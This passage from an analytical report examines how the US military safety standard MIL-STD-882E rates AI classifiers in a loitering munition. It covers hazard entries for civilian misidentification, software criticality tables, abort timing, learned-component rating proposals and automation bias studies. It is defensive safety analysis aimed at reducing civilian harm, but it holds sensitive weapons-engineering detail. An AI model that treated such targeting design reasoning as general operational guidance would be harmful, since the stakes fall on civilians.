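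- The definitions now include *civilian harm*: death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects, that results from military operations during hostilities. The definition also takes in wider effects on the services civilians depend on, "to the extent practicable".
- A paragraph on identifying a system's requirements now gives civilian harm requirements as an example, between electromagnetic effects and pollution prevention.

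The other changes were minor, such as updated references and clearer contract language. Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap or to the severity categories. None of the additions she quotes mentions the three features in the action plan.

The legal weight of these additions varies. When a contract invokes 882E without naming particular tasks, only sections 3 and 4 are mandatory, as GlobalSpec notes, and the foreword is outside them. The requirements paragraph is mandatory, but it only obliges a program to document the requirements that apply to its weapon. If nobody has written a civilian harm requirement for the loitering munition, the paragraph does not create one. The new definition is also mandatory, but it has little effect because the text still does not make civilian harm a kind of mishap.

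Mishaps and civilian harm overlap, but they are not the same. A round that injures a hiker near a test range causes a mishap but not civilian harm, since there are no hostilities. An attack on a real enemy truck that knowingly kills a bystander causes civilian harm but probably isn't a mishap. Attacking a farmer's truck after mistaking it for an enemy truck is arguably both.

Change 1 was still the current version in June 2026, according to GlobalSpec. The working group that maintains the standard planned a draft 882F, following a study of gaps in 882E that it began in May 2023. A sentence in that draft on whether an unintended engagement is a mishap would settle much of the argument. The policy behind Change 1 has not disappeared, since a Joint Staff spokesperson described an enhanced focus on civilian harm as a key part of the 2026 targeting doctrine.

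### Should misidentification go on the hazard list?

The simplest argument for listing misidentification as a hazard is that 882E's definition covers unintentional death, regardless of who dies or how far from the launcher. A death caused by misidentification is unintentional even when the operator fires deliberately. An operator who fires at what looks like an enemy truck and kills a farmer did not intend to kill the farmer, just as the Patriot crew did not intend to kill two British airmen. The usual objection is that firing a weapon is an intentional act, so whatever it hits is a matter for the laws of war. But if "unintentional" excluded every death that followed a deliberate trigger pull, it would also exclude many ordinary accidents, such as when a soldier fires at a practice target and hits someone behind it.

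Directive 3000.09 requires hardware and software to have appropriate system safety, in accordance with 882E, "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". This seems to make wrong targets a concern for the system safety program. But the requirement sits in a list with cybersecurity and anti-tamper devices, so it may mean only that the weapon needs a normal safety program, and the directive never calls an unintended engagement a mishap. Still, Pentagon safety officials seem to see a connection between system safety and wrong targets. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) places Directive 3000.09 and the instruction on joint weapon safety reviews among the policies that support civilian harm mitigation. It is a set of slides, which is weak evidence of policy, but Vega was the system safety lead in the research and engineering office.

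The opponents first argue that a weapon is supposed to cause harm, and that safety boards should not judge how well it does so. They are right about harm to enemies. If the classifier marks an enemy truck as civilian and the operator lets it go, the weapon has been less effective, but the board can usually ignore that. Only harm to friendly forces and civilians needs to go on the hazard list.

Even so, it is hard to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. If engineers have the classifier mark a vehicle only when its score for "military" is very high, it will mark fewer civilian vehicles but miss more enemy ones. A safety board that asks for fewer wrong marks is therefore also asking for a less effective weapon. This is a reason for the board to describe the trade-off to the program and leave the final balance to the officials who accept risk.

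Opponents also say that targeting belongs to commanders and their lawyers, who know the situation on the day, while the engineers finished their work years before. They worry that a commander might treat a safety certificate as a promise that the marked vehicles are enemies. But commanders can allow only for weaknesses they know about. A battery commander in Kuwait could not easily have seen that Patriot's rules were too broad, and could not have rewritten them in a minute if he had. Engineers can widen the picture on the operator's screen or make the drone wait longer before its dive. DeLuca and Vega say one aim of 882E is for programs to build risk management into engineering "rather than addressing hazards as operational considerations". Doctrine has not yet filled this gap. NDTV reports that the revised targeting publication calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions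 but does not supply them.

The best argument against listing is that nobody can give the error rate without knowing where and how troops will use the weapon. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks 2 percent of civilian vehicles as military (*f* = 0.02) and correctly marks 90 percent of military ones (*h* = 0.9). In an area with *C* civilian and *M* military vehicles, the share of marked vehicles that are civilian is:

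*fC* / (*fC* + *hM*)

In an area with 50 military and 50 civilian vehicles, the classifier marks about 45 military vehicles and one civilian one, so about 2 percent of the marks are wrong. On a road with five military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, it marks four or five military vehicles and about ten civilian ones, so roughly 69 percent of the marks are wrong, even though the classifier's error rates are the same in both places. The operator will catch some of the mistakes, but an operator who has just come from the first area may not expect so many. Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003, when there were very few missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

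Supporters can answer that other hazards also depend on use. A bomb is much more likely to cook off on a crowded flight deck than in a bunker, and safety engineers still list that hazard. But engineers have decades of data on fuel fires and very little on what traffic will look like in the next war, so any probability they assigned to a misidentification hazard would be close to a guess.

But the entry is still useful without a trustworthy probability, because someone has to write down the causes, test for them and tell users the conditions in which the tests hold. Leaving the hazard off the list doesn't make the rate any better known. On balance, the case for listing it is stronger, as long as each entry covers what the weapon contributes and does not assess a commander's decisions.

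### Sample entries for the loitering munition

Safety engineers usually describe a hazard by naming the source of harm, what triggers it and who gets hurt. "Classifier error" is too vague to act on. A better entry would read: "Over snow, which the training images don't include, the classifier labels a civilian vehicle as military; the operator approves, and the warhead kills the occupants."

In the table below, the owner is the person in the program who has to reduce the hazard and keep its entry up to date. An official whose rank depends on the risk level still decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The first five hazards could all kill people, so each has the highest severity.

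| Hazard | Possible causes | Owner | Who else needs to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fuze arms before the drone is clear of the crew | Weak spring, assembly error | Fuze engineer | Fuze reviewers |
| The drone turns back towards the launch point | Fault in the flight code, bad navigation data | Flight software lead | Software reviewers (JS-SSA) |
| The operator approves an attack on a civilian vehicle that the classifier marked as military | Gaps in the training pictures, small screen, little time | Classifier lead | JS-SSA, testers, lawyers |
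| The operator approves an attack on a friendly vehicle that the classifier correctly marked as military | No category for friendly vehicles, no friendly positions on the display | Lead systems engineer | JS-SSA, testers, user representatives |
| Civilians reach the target after the link fails, and the operator cannot call off the dive | Jamming, hills between drone and operator | Radio link engineer | JS-SSA, lawyers |
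| The operator approves an attack on a real enemy vehicle, knowing that civilians are close by | A judgment about the value of the target | Unit commander, with a legal adviser | Outside the hazard list |

The third and fourth entries look alike on the battlefield, but different teams need to be responsible for them. More training pictures could reduce attacks on civilian vehicles but would not protect the allied truck, because the classifier already identifies it correctly. Protecting the truck requires a design change, such as showing the known positions of friendly units on the operator's screen, and the classifier team may have no authority over that screen.

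The commander remains responsible for the sixth hazard because a better classifier would not change it. But the commander still depends on how the third is handled. If testers tried the classifier only in a desert in summer, its owner has to state that in the crew's manual, in words that someone launching from a snowfield will notice.

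## Rating software by the standard's tables

Once a hazard is on the list, engineers decide how much work the software behind it needs. The tables in MIL-STD-882E combine the severity of the mishap and the software's degree of control into a *software criticality index* from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

*MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing (Smith, 2012), sets out four steps. An engineer starts with an identified hazard, picks the category that describes the software's control, combines that category with the hazard's severity to get the index, and checks whether the developers did the work that goes with that index. If they did, the results feed into a new assessment of the hazard's risk. If they didn't, the engineer assigns a risk level based only on the index.

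The tables are in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of 882E. Hales lists no revisions to them in Change 1.

### How bad the mishap could be

The severity categories cover harm to people, harm to the environment and financial loss. The worst possible outcome sets the category, so a mishap that could kill one person is Catastrophic even if it would cause almost no financial loss.

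| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
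| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A function is *safety-critical* if its failure could lead to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, and *safety-related* if the worst result is Marginal or Negligible. The definitions of the control categories also use these terms, which causes some problems.

### How much control the software has

The *software control category* depends mainly on whether anything outside the software can detect a fault and intervene before someone gets hurt. The standard calls whatever intervenes a "control entity". It doesn't define the term, but the context suggests that a control entity can be a person or a separate device.

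| Control category | What the software does | What could prevent the mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause a mishap | Nothing that has a planned way to detect the fault and intervene |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | Independent safety mechanisms with time to intervene, or the operator's planned response |
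| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or produces safety-critical information for critical decisions | Several independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition |
| 4 Influential | Produces safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions | The operator does not have to act to avoid the mishap |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor provides or carries safety-significant information | Not applicable |

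In 882E, "semi-autonomous" describes a software function that acts without waiting for permission but leaves time for something else to stop it, while Directive 3000.09 uses the word for a weapon whose operator chooses the targets. A drone that picks its own target while an operator watches could therefore be autonomous under the directive and contain a semi-autonomous function under the standard.

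Category 3 is harder to qualify for than it looks because a program needs redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition, and a mechanism that protects against one hazard may do nothing about another. For example, a device that stops the loitering munition from flying back over its crew does not stop it from attacking a farmer's truck misidentified as military.

The definition of Category 4 uses the term "safety-related", which refers to mishaps that are at worst Marginal. Read strictly, the category excludes any display whose errors could kill someone. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because the standard's own matrix includes an index for Category 4 software with Catastrophic severity. Still, a program that claims Category 4 for a potentially lethal error should expect the claim to be disputed.

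### From the two categories to an index

The engineer finds the index where the control category meets the severity:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

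Each index carries a *level of rigor*, the minimum set of analysis and test tasks for that function:

| Index | Minimum work | Risk level if the work is undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse the requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse the requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
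| 4 | Carry out safety-specific tests | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have judged the function "Not Safety" | None |

People can easily confuse the matrix with the risk table of severity and probability, which it resembles. An index of 1 means that a mistake in the software could do a lot of harm, so the developers must look harder for mistakes. It doesn't mean that the software is dangerous or that a board should reject it.

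If the developers skip or leave unfinished the work required for an index of 1, the program manager must either pay to complete it or prepare a formal acceptance of High risk, which only the service's acquisition executive can approve. The same applies if nobody specified the tasks, so a gap in the contract can also send the decision to that executive.

Completing the tasks doesn't guarantee a low risk. In an appendix to the standard, the Department of Defense offers an optional method for rating a software defect by the safeguards that remain to prevent a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High if no independent interlock remains, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain.

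Under the standard's tables, a known defect can be rated a lower risk than an unexamined program. Suppose engineers analyse a function with an index of 1 and find a defect that could start a dive by mistake, though an operator could still call it off. Under the appendix, that risk is Serious. Without the analysis, they would have had to record it as High. This should reassure managers who worry that a thorough review will only turn up bad news.

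### The loitering munition in four designs

The hazard in this example is that the munition attacks a civilian vehicle that its classifier marked as military. The severity is Catastrophic in every design because the attack could kill the people inside. The designs differ in what the classifier can make the drone do.

In the *no-intervention* design, the drone dives on any vehicle that the classifier marks as military, and the crew has no radio link to stop it. In the *abort* design, the drone also chooses the vehicle and starts the dive, but the operator watches the video and has time to call off the dive.

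In the *interlock* design, the classifier can only request a dive. Hand-written code on a separate processor refuses the request unless the vehicle is at a position a scout has confirmed as an enemy's. The operator must also approve the attack after watching video without the classifier's marks. Either check can stop an attack on a civilian vehicle, and neither depends on the classifier being right.

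In the *advice-only* design, the classifier draws boxes around vehicles on the operator's screen and has no connection to the flight controls. The operator examines the video, chooses a target and commands the attack.

| Design | Control category | Index | Analysis required, besides in-depth safety testing | Risk level if undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |
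| Abort | 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |
| Interlock | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | Serious |
| Advice only | 4 | 3 | Requirements, architecture | Medium |

Giving the operator an abort button moves the classifier from Category 1 to Category 2, but if the weapon can kill, the index stays at 1 and the code review is still required. If the worst possible result were a Critical mishap, such as the loss of a hand, the same change would move the index from 1 to 2.

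The button can still make the weapon safer, because the operator may catch some of the classifier's mistakes. A reviewer who uses the appendix's method can also count the abort as a remaining human action. But the button needs new software to show the operator what the drone is about to hit and carry the abort command back. If that software fails or runs late, the button will not prevent the death. Engineers must therefore rate this software too, and it would probably also fall into Category 2 with an index of 1.

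The munition described earlier falls between these designs, since its operator approves each attack from the marked picture and can still abort. The program office might claim Category 4, because nothing happens if the operator does nothing. A reviewer could answer that an operator with a few seconds and a small screen will tend to rely on the mark. The approval and the abort also come from the same person looking at the same picture, so they are hardly independent, which points to Category 2.

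The program office would then give the classifier an index of 3, and the reviewer would give it an index of 1. Index 1 requires code analysis and index 3 doesn't, and code analysis is the task that suits a neural network least. The standard's definitions don't make clear which index is right, so the program should raise the question with the software panel (JS-SSA) while the design can still change.

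### What the handbook and the guide add

The standard describes the work for each index in only a line or two and refers engineers to NATO's AOP-52 and the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (JSSSEH, 2010) for details. The handbook first appeared in 1999. The 2010 version revised the older control categories to suit unmanned systems and groups of connected systems, and 882E later adopted its definitions. The handbook abbreviates the criticality index as SCI, while the standard uses SwCI.

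Its main addition is the distinction between two kinds of work. The first builds confidence that each safety function does what its designers intended and nothing else, and the level of rigor applies to this work. The second starts from a hazard and traces how hardware, software and people could cause it. A program needs both, because software that works correctly can still contribute to an accident. For example, the munition's flight code could be free of errors and still steer towards the crew if a faulty sensor gave it the wrong position.

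The handbook describes the index as most valuable early, when engineers are deciding which jobs to give to software. They can reduce the software's autonomy, cut the number of safety functions, and keep those that remain in separate modules or on separate processors. The handbook also notes that developers often choose software to save weight, power or maintenance when a simpler device would do the job and would likely be cheaper to assess. For the munition, a mechanical stop might replace a page of code and the analysis it requires.

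The handbook leaves the detailed tasks to each program. It lists possible tasks, but the wording is deliberately vague so that programs won't copy it into their own plans. This seems to have made the handbook hard for some offices to use. Smith (2017), in *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook Implementation Guide*, reports that programs new to software safety had difficulty finding what they needed in the handbook's 344 pages.

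The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) is a much shorter guide written to solve that problem. It divides the work into 13 tasks, from the first management plan to support after fielding, and an appendix has a table of rigor tasks that programs can adapt. The Authorities' reviewers also advise the boards, so the guide is a good indication of what these reviewers expect to see.

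The *functional hazard analysis* is one of the most useful of the 13 tasks. Engineers list everything the system does, including undocumented functions, which are common in bought-in components. For each function, they ask what would happen if it were unavailable, gave a wrong or partial result, ran out of sequence, or ran at the wrong time. The worst outcome sets the severity for the whole function. For example, the crew loses an attack if the munition's abort command runs too early, but someone may die if the command is unavailable, so the abort function is rated Catastrophic.

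The guide allows programs to *tailor* the rigor tasks, which means changing or dropping some of them. The program must justify each change, and both the government office and the developer must approve it. The guide strongly recommends asking the review authorities to agree as well. It accepts that money and time sometimes drive these changes, but warns that this will probably add risk. A program can also tailor the standard's own tables with formal approval from its service, although 882E advises that a tailored matrix should require at least as much work as the original.

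If the government's statement of work leaves out the safety tasks, the developer has no contractual obligation to do them. A program office should therefore settle the rigor table before it asks companies for bids. At that point, it may not yet know whether any bidder will propose a trained component.

### Whether newer editions exist

The 2010 handbook still appears to be the latest. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for it, *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), listed it as active and most current in June 2026. The joint guide came out in June 2016, with revisions in October 2017 and March 2018. The March 2018 edition, Revision B, followed a review by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that the Navy had initiated, and mainly changed the section on analysing code. No later revision seems to be public, but the software panel may be working from a draft, so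 a program should ask.

The standard could change further. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024 and was prioritizing them. A revised version, 882F, would follow only if the working group recommended keeping and revising the standard and a Pentagon council approved. The group had also looked for an industry standard to replace it. According to Hales, it identified 31 candidates, judged only one worth a full evaluation, and rejected that one in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. A program starting now should plan to use the existing tables, with their known gaps.

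### Where ratings go wrong

The guide assigns an index to each software function. A program that gives the whole weapon a single index will put too much effort into some functions or too little into others. If it gives everything an index of 1, its engineers will spend as much effort on the battery display as on the code that starts the dive. If it settles on 3 as an average, nobody will analyse the design or code of the functions that could kill someone. One component can also need several ratings. A munition's classifier that marks vehicles for the operator and also steers the camera towards them performs two functions with different consequences.

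Ratings can go out of date when engineers connect the weapon to something new. The standard advises them to reconsider the control category of older software when it becomes part of a larger group of systems. A classifier rated as advisory on one drone might later send its marks to a second drone that attacks without human approval. Some weapon programs have tried to limit "safety-critical" to functions whose failure alone would cause a mishap. According to the handbook, joint review boards often reject that definition, because a function with a backup in one system can be the only safeguard in a larger one.

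Another mistake is to count an operator who has no time to act. Suppose the munition in the abort design dives from 600 metres away at 50 metres per second, which takes 12 seconds. The operator needs three seconds to notice the problem and five to decide, the command takes one second to arrive, and the drone needs four to pull out:

3 + 5 + 1 + 4 = 13 seconds

The operator's abort comes a second too late, so the classifier belongs in Category 1. In this case the index stays at 1 whichever category the program claims, but claiming the wrong one can still change a defect's rating. With the category corrected, the appendix's method would no longer count the abort as a remaining human action, so a defect that a reviewer had rated Serious would become High.

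The standard's note on Category 2 displays assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. This seems backwards, since an operator with less time than the task requires cannot control the hazard. Engineers should record the time available and the time needed for each function, with evidence for both.

The operator needs a way to detect the fault as well as time to act. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute, but nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misclassified it. An operator who sees a small grey shape in the snow and the label "military" is in a similar position, even with 30 seconds to spare.

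Programs can also avoid analysis by lowering the severity rating. For example, an engineer might argue that the operator would catch any wrong mark, so the worst realistic result is a wasted $60,000 drone. That makes the severity Negligible and the index 4, which requires only testing, with no analysis. Rating severity this way counts the operator twice, because the control category already takes the operator into account. The joint guide avoids this by using the unmitigated severity, meaning the harm that would follow if nothing stopped the failure.

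There is still some room for disagreement, because the handbook calls for the "credible-normal" worst case, which lets engineers ignore far-fetched chains of events. An engineer could reasonably leave out a crash that sets off a fuel depot several miles away. But a civilian vehicle usually has someone in it, so a death is a normal consequence of attacking one.

A classifier whose label helps someone decide whether to attack a vehicle doesn't qualify for Category 5, even if a program calls it a display feature, because software in that category can't provide safety-significant information. If the program claims Category 5 anyway, safety engineers should still enter the function in their records as "Not Safety", which gives a reviewer an entry to question.

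## Whether learned behaviour should change the rating

Suppose two companies each offer a vehicle finder for the loitering munition. One uses rules that engineers wrote about length, engine heat and tracks, and the other uses a neural network trained on labelled pictures. Both draw the same boxes on the same screen, and the operator has the same few seconds to approve or refuse an attack. Under MIL-STD-882E, both belong in the same software control category, and because a wrong box from either could kill someone, they also get the same software criticality index.

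A reviewer can read the first company's rules and notice that they would classify a long tractor with a hot engine as military, but nobody can find such an error by reading the network. Practitioners disagree about whether the rating should reflect this difference.

### What a higher index would buy

The main reason to leave the index alone is that it describes the potential harm, and a wrong output does the same harm whether hand-written rules or learned weights produced it. The required analysis and testing should reduce doubt about the component, so raising the index because of that doubt arguably counts it twice.

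The main reason to raise the rating for learned software is that the same index gives less confidence in a network. At index 1, developers must analyse the code, and one common technique is *modified condition/decision coverage*, in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule with three conditions joined by "and", four well-chosen tests are enough. But a network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, so a few pictures can exercise every branch without showing whether the network confuses tractors with tanks. A higher rating for learned software would also give weapon programs a reason to choose written rules where they would be enough.

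A higher index would mostly add the wrong work, though. The no-intervention and abort designs of the munition already have an index of 1, the highest. Moving the advice-only design from 3 to 1 would add design and code analysis, which reveal the least about a network. Changing the tasks assigned to each index looks more useful than changing the index.

The existing definitions can also account for learned behaviour better than they seem to. A control category depends partly on whether something outside the software can detect a fault in time. The first company can warn crews that its rules confuse long tractors with military vehicles, so they know what to look for. The second company can list the mistakes it found in testing but can't be sure that the list covers the important ones. A reviewer could therefore place the second company's network in a more demanding category than the first company's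 rules without changing the standard.

### Keeping the tables and taking authority away

The clearest defence of the existing tables comes from Navy safety engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition research symposium. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the WSESRB's parent office, funded the work. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* applies the standard's method to a fictional system in which two trucks carry two robots part of the way to a customer, and the robots walk the rest and hand over hazardous packages. A neural network recognises the customer from the side. Handing a package to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap, so the robots are a fair stand-in for a weapon that picks the wrong target.

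The engineers found no gap in how the functional hazard analysis rates a function. The severity, control category and index came out the same whether or not the function was learned. They found a gap after the rating, where a learned function with an index of 1 would need code-level analysis that nobody can complete. They propose redesigning the system so that the function falls into Category 3, where the index for a Catastrophic mishap is 2 and the standard doesn't require code analysis.

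They add three columns to the hazard analysis to push designers that way:

- In one column, engineers score the function as an "AI Type". It earns a point if developers built it from approximations such as simulated data, and another if they used a sample of the cases it will meet. A score of 1 or 2 means it needs the extra questions.
- Another column asks whether the function needs machine learning at all, or whether ordinary code could handle it, perhaps by splitting the problem into smaller groups.
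- The last column asks why the function has to be autonomous. If the design can't include a person or a conventional device as a check, the program must describe the method's weaknesses, where its training data came from, and whether anyone independent will review the data.

The munition's classifier scores at least 1 because its training pictures show only a sample of the world's vehicles, and 2 if some of the pictures are synthetic. The questions would then give the program a reason to choose the interlock design, which has a hand-written check and an operator who watches unmarked video, over the no-intervention design.

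The score depends on how developers built the software, so a frozen classifier still earns a point even though it always gives the same answer to the same picture. But some ordinary software would earn one too. For example, a short formula that engineers fitted to test flights to predict how far the drone glides would earn a point because it was also built from a sample, even though a reviewer can check it by hand.

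The method helps less when nobody can take authority away from the software. If jamming cuts the radio link, the operator can't intervene, and a small drone may not have room for a second sensor. The extra documentation doesn't lower the index, so the function stays at 1. Because its code analysis hasn't been done, a High risk goes to the acquisition executive, so at least someone senior makes the decision.

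Sources also disagree about how far a redesign can lower the rating. Nagy and Sivapragasam treat Category 3 as the safest category available to software that supplies safety-critical information about a Catastrophic hazard. On that reading, the advice-only design could claim at best Category 3 and an index of 2, not Category 4 and an index of 3, and even that would require several independent safeguards. With one operator and no other check, it could fall back to Category 2 and an index of 1. They follow the strict wording of Category 4, but the standard's own matrix seems to contradict that wording.

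Nagy and Miller (2021) are more optimistic in a companion paper, *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*. They argue that adding human involvement lowers a function's criticality, so no code check is needed. For a weapon that can kill, this is true only if the change moves the function to Category 3 or beyond, and an abort button alone doesn't do that.

### The Army's levels of teaming

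The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command starts instead with how a system and its user divide the work. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) lays out six levels, which closely follow a scheme the European Union Aviation Safety Agency developed for civil aircraft. The examples in the right-hand column are inferences about the munition.

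| Level | How people and the system share the work | Example on the loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system augments human abilities | A network sharpens the video |
| 1B | The system helps a person make decisions | The classifier marks vehicles and the operator picks one |
| 2A | The person and the system cooperate | The classifier requests a dive and the operator approves it |
| 2B | The person and the system collaborate | The operator and the classifier divide the search between them and adjust as they go |
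| 3A | The system decides or acts, and a person can override it | The drone starts its dive and the operator can abort |
| 3B | The system decides or acts, and nobody can override it | The drone dives with no radio link |

The office expects requests to release systems at levels 1 through 3A, so it doesn't appear to be planning for a munition like the one in the last row. The scale is easy to explain to a program manager, and it separates kinds of assistance that 882E's Category 4 groups together. But the presentation contains no rule for converting a level into a criticality index.

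The two scales can give very different ratings because the Army's levels leave out severity. A network that chooses which video to store for later training, with no override, would be at 3B, but it can't hurt anyone and would have an index of 5. The levels also count only people as a check. Suppose a version of the munition has no operator, but two independent devices, neither of them learned, can each block the dive. It would be at 3B on the Army's scale but might qualify for Category 3 and an index of 2 under 882E.

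The more worrying disagreement concerns the original munition, whose operator approves attacks from the marked picture. It would probably be at 1B or 2A, in the lower half of the Army's scale, but a reviewer could still give it an index of 1 under 882E. A program office that quoted only the Army level would give a reassuring impression of a function that might need the most work.

The levels may work best as an extra description beside the index. The office has begun to revise its own software safety regulation, and its plan marks the criteria for control authority and level of rigor as needing adaptation for AI. Mutuel also recommends a hazard analysis method called system-theoretic process analysis as a partial solution. Engineers first list commands that would be unsafe in a given situation, then look for reasons why someone or something might issue them. One such command is "The operator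 approves a dive on a civilian vehicle," which engineers can list without finding a broken part.

### Treating learned software as autonomous

A stricter approach would put every learned component in Category 1 until the program proves that it belongs in another category. No US safety authority appears to have published this as a rule, but the reasoning is familiar. Nagy and Sivapragasam observe that in many applications the learned component is the only part of the system that examines the data and makes a decision. If nothing else can detect the classifier's errors, the other safeguards may be weaker than they look on a diagram.

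Applied without exceptions, the rule would give all four designs the same index:

| Design | 882E's tables | Nagy and Sivapragasam's reading | Learned means autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abort | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interlock | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Advice only | 3 | 2 at best | 1 |

This would remove much of a program's reason to build the interlock, because the hand-written check costs money, adds weight and rejects some valid targets, and it would not improve the rating. Doing this would also contradict the standard's definition of Category 1, since the interlock can stop the attack.

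A softer version makes more sense. The program would start at Category 1 and have to show that each safeguard works independently of the classifier. This is easy to show for the hand-written check in the interlock design, which compares a position with a scout's report and doesn't use the classifier's label. It is harder to show for an operator who looks only at marked video. This version gives much the same results as a careful reading of the current tables, but the program has to supply the evidence instead of waiting for a reviewer to object.

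### Rating the data and the model separately

Devoid and Middendorf (2024), two engineers at the safety contractor A-P-T Research, think the ordinary software process misses hazards that come from machine learning. In *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, they call it a mistake to believe that a software safety program can simply absorb machine learning components, partly because a software engineer may not know how to judge whether training data is valid, and a statistician may not know which errors could kill someone.

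A separate level-of-rigor analysis of the learned component first determines how deep the later work should go. Four more analyses cover how the component fits into the whole system, the conditions in which it will operate, its data, and the model itself, including whether it has too few or too many layers for the job. The results go back into the program's ordinary hazard tracking.

For the munition, the analysis of operating conditions would show that crews may launch over snow, and the data analysis would show that the pictures came from a desert. Neither result depends on how much authority the classifier has, so the analyses would reveal the gap in both the advice-only and no-intervention designs. A program could complete the tasks 882E lists for the advice-only design and still miss the gap if the test pictures came from the same desert.

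The paper gives no criteria for the level-of-rigor analysis, so two engineers could analyze the same classifier to very different depths. The contractor's definition of AI is also a poor fit, because it depends on the software being able to give different outputs for the same input. A frozen classifier normally doesn't, so a program could argue that the process doesn't apply to it, a loophole that the Navy engineers' scoring closes.

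The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Nagy and Sivapragasam leave the index alone but add questions about training data at the next stage, the subsystem hazard analysis. They ask, for example, whether a corrupted message from another part of the system would require more training data, and whether developers could find or simulate enough of it. The Navy has since developed fourteen rigor tasks for AI, and Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, spreads them over five stages of development, with four to nine tasks at each stage. The two sides still disagree about whether the learned component should have its own rigor rating. A program could reasonably use 882E's index to decide how much work to do and the data and model analyses to decide what that work should be.

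### Whether an approving operator is an independent check

Most of these methods give credit when a person approves the machine's proposals. The amount of credit depends on whether that person would notice a wrong proposal.

Suppose the classifier wrongly marks 2 percent of civilian vehicles as military, and an operator working without marks would mistake 5 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. If the two kinds of error were independent, both would happen for

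0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

of civilian vehicles, or one in a thousand. On the road with 495 civilian vehicles, the classifier would mark about ten of them, and the operator would approve an attack on one of those about half the time. But if seeing the mark makes the operator approve 65 percent of the wrong proposals, the rate is

0.02 × 0.65 = 0.013

which is thirteen times higher, and the operator would approve attacks on about six civilian vehicles on that road.

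The 65 percent figure comes from *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), an experiment on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. University students performed a simulated flight task that included watching gauges, and some had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students who had it missed about 41 percent of those events, compared with about 3 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

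Both kinds of error matter for the munition. Following a wrong instruction is like approving a mark on a farmer's truck. Missing an event the aid didn't mention is like overlooking people beside the target because the classifier marks only vehicles.

A second operator or better training may not fully fix this. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced problems and to follow wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but not the number of problems they missed. Two operators looking at the same marked picture are therefore poor evidence of the several independent safeguards that Category 3 requires.

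The participants were students using a simulator in the 1990s, so the percentages should not go into a weapon's hazard record. In a more recent study with a task closer to the military one, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice that they could accept or reject. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, but the result suggests that a short introductory course might leave crews with just enough knowledge to rely on AI too much.

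Supporters of human approval can reasonably argue that people and classifiers often make different mistakes. A network may label a snow-covered tractor as an armoured vehicle when anyone with a clear view would see a tractor. The experiments show that people often fail to use information they have, which is a reason to design the task differently. In the interlock design, the operator decides from unmarked video and so has to look at the vehicle. The operator's check still isn't fully independent of the classifier, because both could mistake a civilian truck for a military one if the army uses the same type.

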